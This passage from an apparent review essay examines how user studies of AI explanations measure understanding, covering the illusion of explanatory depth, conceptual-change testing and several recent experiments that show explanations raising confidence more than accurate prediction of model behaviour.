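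Students' belief that a system stores its examples and looks them up later didn't change significantly. Marx and colleagues had feared that the workshop might strengthen this belief, but found no sign that it did. The activities gave students little reason to doubt it, because a classifier that does badly on unfamiliar backgrounds behaves much as a collection of stored photographs would. The misconception and the target model therefore led to similar predictions throughout the workshop.

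Students did worse on one item after the workshop, when fewer of them accepted the correct statement that ChatGPT "generates text using rules it has learned itself". The average score did not show this decline. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop had stressed the developers' role so heavily that students underestimated how much the system learns by itself.

Marx and colleagues also tested whether students' prior ideas predicted how much they learned. They counted the misconceptions each student had chosen at the start, with separate counts for those that came from ordinary programming and those that came from thinking of AI as human-like. Together, the two counts explained only about 3% of the differences in learning, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that teachers may not need to tailor lessons on the core concepts to students' existing ideas, but still recommend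 confronting misconceptions directly.

The study measured learning by the change in how many true statements students recognised, and ignored whether they had stopped accepting false ones. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether misconceptions make conceptual change harder. Some of the misconceptions counted at the start were probably just guesses, which would hide a real relationship between misconceptions and learning.

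The study had no control group, and participants took the second test immediately after the workshop. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions again, and nobody knows how much of it lasted. Even so, the breakdown by concept is more useful than a satisfaction rating because it shows which belief the next version of the workshop needs to address.

### Bloom's taxonomy as a rival yardstick

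Some researchers would judge AI explanations by Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals by the kind of thinking they require. The revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A person at the "remember" level can recall that a bank's model uses income, while a person at the "apply" level can use that knowledge to work out what might change a decision.

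*Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) applies the first three levels to counterfactual explanations. Its sample questions range from what the terms mean to how the system would respond to a changed input. But in the experiment it proposes, an explanation succeeds if the user agrees that it is satisfactory and comprehensible, and the best result is for both a novice and an expert to agree. The shaded question about the Australian prime minister could pass this test as easily as it could pass a satisfaction survey.

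The taxonomy is still an improvement on what many designers do now, because a designer who has to write down what users should be able to do afterwards can at least check whether they can do it. For *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, Sneirson, Chai and Howley surveyed 33 designers of interactive AI explanations and interviewed nine. All nine said learning goals had played a part in their work, but six judged success at least partly by praise and public response. One was unsure how to measure success, but said that "people like them on Twitter and that seems good".

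Bloom's levels, like the scale from shallow to deep understanding, describe what people can do with an idea, whether or not the idea is right. The user who thought the shaded words were search terms could reach the fourth level by analysing why one question based on that theory worked better than another.

An evaluator can use the taxonomy to set how demanding a question is, and conceptual-change research to decide which misconceptions the wrong answers should reveal. For example, a question at the "evaluate" level could ask users to criticise a chatbot's excuse that it had "misread the record". Someone who has the target mental model should object that there was no record, while someone who still believes the chatbot looks up answers in a database might only complain that it should have read the record more carefully.

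## What user studies of AI explanations have shown

The quickest way to evaluate an explanation of an AI system is to ask users whether they understand the system. Testing them takes longer and often shows that they understand less than they think. Psychologists had already found that people overestimate their understanding of everyday objects such as zippers and can openers.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

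In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. Finally, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

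People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later studies found this overestimation in experts and children too.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Learners also seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when somebody explains something to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they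 could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

Rozenblit and Keil's writing task is better at exposing gaps in knowledge than misconceptions. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database could write that it reads the question, searches its records and displays the matching entry. They would never get stuck, so their rating of their own understanding may not fall. The later steps would be more useful, because this person could fail a question about the mechanism and would see that the expert's account differs from their own.

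Chromik's *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (2021) summarises two studies in which he and his colleagues looked for the illusion among users of AI explanations. In one, 40 people thought aloud in sessions with a researcher, and in the other, 107 people took part online. Both groups saw feature attributions for individual outputs. They rated their understanding at five points, between tasks such as explaining the system in their own words and predicting its behaviour.

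In both studies, average ratings fell as people worked through the tasks. Those who relied on quick rules of thumb spent less time and did worse on the tests than those who reasoned more carefully, yet they felt they understood more. Ratings can fall even when an explanation has taught people something, because they can still discover that they learned less than they thought. But a company that asked for a single rating straight after the explanation would probably have got too favourable an answer.

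### Confidence without better predictions

More recent studies have looked at explanations written by language models. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts that explained AI predictions, including a heatmap of a suspected fault on a circuit board. Everyone saw the charts once with an accompanying text written by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without it, in random order. After each chart, they rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement about trusting its prediction.

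With the text, average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Felt understanding rose for all seven charts. An earlier study with 63 people and text from an older model found similar gains.

Nobody tested whether participants understood the charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible text could have created an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks for high-stakes uses. The wording of the rating also allows the confusion about "how it works", since someone could agree that they understand the model because they now know which part of the circuit board to inspect.

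The text for the circuit board also reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had asked the language model to include such figures where it could. The accuracy gain is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. Felt understanding rose most for the circuit board chart.

The researchers found larger gains among people who used explainable-AI tools less often. This is hard to interpret because 59% of the participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for people recruited online, and many of them were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots.

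In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each percentage covers 700 questions, so the improvement is about 15 more correct predictions and could easily be due to chance. Confidence might have risen a little anyway, because people were considering each question for the second time. The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without an explanation.

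The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a principle that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question, but could mislead by including a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how people can abandon a correct prediction after reading an explanation.

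Volunteers did worst when the altered question changed an assumption, such as whether France has a king or a president. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On a concept inventory, a score this far below chance would suggest a shared misconception. The evidence for one is weaker here because the volunteers often expressed uncertainty in their comments on such questions.

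The researchers also had language models make the predictions. Their average accuracy rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of explanation, compared with two points for the volunteers. On the questions that people also answered, model and human answers matched only about 60% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the language models were also tested on explanations that the volunteers never saw, but it is a good reason not to test explanations on simulated users alone.

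### Better answers and what they measure

Ratings can also fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose when fictional Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age to claim after each one.

The researchers divided the participants into three equal groups. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic explanations, which sound informative but add nothing, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits". The third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then worked on ten new cases without help.

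People who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 years after none. Only the advantage over the placebic group was statistically significant. The actionable group also earned significantly larger cash bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Even so, people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were actionable or placebic.

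People who did better on the test tended to rate the practice session and the explanations as more helpful. They gave these ratings after seeing their errors and bonuses, so doing well may have raised the ratings. If a company surveys users after an easy task, its explanation could therefore get high ratings because the task was easy.

The experiment usefully included an empty explanation for comparison and tested participants without help. But the lesson was about pensions, so a participant could learn that claiming a pension late is better for people who live long and still be completely wrong about how the AI agent reached its advice.

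In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested what people learned about the AI itself. They showed 236 people how an AI system valued Dutch houses, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group got no explanation, and the second got feature attributions. The third got ordinary counterfactual explanations, which give one set of changes that would have lowered the valuation by €50,000, such as changing the living area to 95 square metres. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give ranges, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

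For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's valuation and estimated the true price. People with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people with no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation made no reliable difference, but the interval group didn't do significantly better than those groups. For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's valuation before seeing either, and none of the explanations improved these estimates.

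Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors on the first 20 houses as better understanding of the model, but they could also come from greater reliance on it. When participants later chose between making their own estimate and using the AI's, the interval group chose the AI more often than the group with no explanation. Moving an estimate closer to the AI's fairly accurate valuation would have reduced the error even if the participant learned nothing about how the AI produced it. Predicting the AI's valuations is a better test of a mental model, and the explanations showed no benefit on that test.

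### When an explanation hides a fault

The AI in the house study worked as intended. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) instead gave a fault to AI systems that answer questions about pictures, and tested whether explanations would help people find it. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a grayscale copy of the picture, while participants saw it in colour. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations. Both groups rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

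People who saw explanations gave higher ratings for every ability, although the researchers had expected explanations to reveal the problem with colour. For the grayscale pictures, the average rating for recognising colours was about 1.7 out of 5 without explanations and 2.2 with them. Both ratings are low because the researchers deliberately chose items that the systems got wrong in grayscale.

The explanations often mentioned colours that the systems couldn't have detected. Asked to name the season in a summer scene, one system answered "fall" and gave the explanation that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had probably produced "green" because the word so often goes with trees. A user would naturally conclude from this explanation that the system could detect colour.

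The study shows that an explanation can make a wrong answer look more competent. It is weaker evidence about lasting mental models, because each participant saw a mixture of systems, with and without the fault, and had little chance to form a consistent idea of any one.

Showing people the grayscale picture would have been much more informative. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tried something similar with speech. Their 45 participants listened to French recordings, read machine translations and decided which sentences to send to a professional translator. Another AI system then used the English text to answer a question. Participants earned points if its answer was correct and lost points for each sentence they sent, so they did best by predicting exactly where the translation had failed.

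Fifteen people got no explanation. Fifteen saw a transcript of what the system had heard, and 15 saw likely errors highlighted in the translation.

| Explanation | Questions answered correctly | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

The highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because people often sent highlighted sentences whether or not they mattered. Counting only correct answers would have made the highlights look like the best explanation. The transcript did slightly better than no explanation on both measures, but its effect seemed to depend on how well people knew French. Intermediate speakers averaged higher scores with it (56.7) than without it (30.0), while fluent speakers averaged lower scores with it (54.2) than without it (71.0). Each of these averages comes from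 only five or six people.

Someone who speaks French can hear a mistake without knowing anything about the system, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean they have a good mental model of it. Participants improved with practice, except those with basic French. They learned most easily from obvious signs, such as incomplete or unnatural English. They had more trouble learning that the system translated passages about sports worse than passages about science, which is the kind of general knowledge that would help them with a new recording.

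### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from accurate explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk. They chose simple models so they could be certain the explanations were correct. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it showed to be true or false, and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

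One explanation was a bar chart that ranked factors such as glucose by their overall importance to the model. An open statement for this chart was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart showed how much each factor mattered, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left open |
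| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of predictions for different values of two factors | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of factors | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People least often recognised the limits of the two explanations they read best. Guessing among the three options would have given a score of about 33%, so most people were drawing conclusions that the ranking didn't support. They were also more confident than those who saw that the chart didn't settle the question.

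Each kind of explanation was tested with different statements, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the statements were. People may also avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like admitting defeat. But the result fits with that of Chromik and his colleagues, whose participants drew conclusions about a system's general behaviour from explanations of single outputs. Xuan and colleagues also found mistakes in the other direction, from a global explanation to an individual case. They followed up with the interviews and redesigned chatbot described at the start, looking for ways to stop people from drawing such conclusions.

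### What these studies could detect

The table compares the seven studies published since 2024 with what a test of conceptual change would need.

| Study | Recorded prior ideas? | Questions that separate a misconception from the target model? | Tested new contexts? | Tested after a delay? | Control group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xuan and colleagues, 200 people | No | Partly: they detect misreadings of the explanation | No | No | No group without an explanation |
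| Sieker and colleagues, 160 people | No | Partly: separate ratings for colour and other abilities | No | No | Yes |
| Shymanski and colleagues, 189 people | Only self-rated knowledge of pensions | No | New cases of the same task | No | Yes, with no explanation or an empty one |
| Hong and Roth, 28 people | Partly: predictions and reasons before the explanation | No | Altered versions of the same question | No | No, only each person's earlier predictions |
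| Röber and colleagues, 236 people | No | No | New houses, same AI | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, 45 people | No | No | New passages, same system | No | Yes |
| Truss and colleagues, 128 people | No | No, only ratings | No | No | Same people, without the text |

None of these studies followed up with participants later, and none began by asking them how they thought the system worked. When an explanation helped, we can't tell from the results whether it filled a gap in people's knowledge, replaced a misconception, or improved their answers while a misconception remained. Some people may also have improved while others got worse in cases where an explanation made no overall difference.

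Most of these omissions would be easy to fix. In the house study, for example, the AI had learned a fixed relationship between ten features of a house and its price, but some participants may have believed that it looked up recent sales of similar houses. The researchers could have asked, before and after the explanations, whether the AI's valuation of a house would change if the identical house next door sold for a record sum tomorrow. Participants who believed in the lookup would say yes, while those with the target model would say that it could change only if the developers retrained the system.

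### Explanations for a single decision

Many AI explanations are designed only to help someone make a better decision about one case. Their designers could reasonably argue that these explanations don't need to change anyone's concepts.

For the circuit-board inspectors, this reply is mostly right. In the original study by Senoner and colleagues, the heatmaps raised the share of defects that inspectors caught from 82% to 93% without slowing them down. Inspectors can see for themselves whether the highlighted component is damaged, so it hardly matters if they think that programmers wrote a rule for every possible defect.

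The reply holds here because inspectors can check the areas the heatmap highlights, and they will have a new heatmap for the next board. Users can't check an explanation of a house valuation as directly, but it may still help someone who only needs a better estimate of today's price. In both cases, task accuracy is a sensible measure of success, and asking users how neural networks learn would waste their time.

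The reply fails when people apply what they have inferred to other cases, which they often do unprompted. Even the inspector might conclude that an area without highlights has no faults. That would be wrong if the board had a kind of defect that the AI can't detect, and the heatmap would give no sign of it.

The house study found a similar change in behaviour. Interval counterfactuals were meant to help people with individual valuations, but after seeing them, people also left more decisions to the AI on houses shown without an explanation. This was reasonable in the experiment, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But people who had seen the counterfactuals were no better than other participants at predicting the AI's valuations, so they had little basis for recognising a house that it would value badly.

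Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions carry the same risk. Suppose an applicant learns that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. If she reapplies with the higher income and nothing else has changed, the bank will approve her. But she might conclude that income matters most to the bank and take on a car loan once she gets a raise, and the bank might then refuse her again because of the debt. In the disease study, only 39% of people recognised that a counterfactual doesn't show which of the factors it mentions is more important.

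An evaluator can find out whether users generalise by giving them a second case without an explanation. The applicant could predict the bank's decision on someone with a higher income and more debt, and say how sure she is. If she says she can't tell, the explanation probably hasn't misled her, and helping with her own application may be enough. If she confidently predicts an approval, the bank needs to tell her what the explanation doesn't show, even though it was only meant to cover her own loan.
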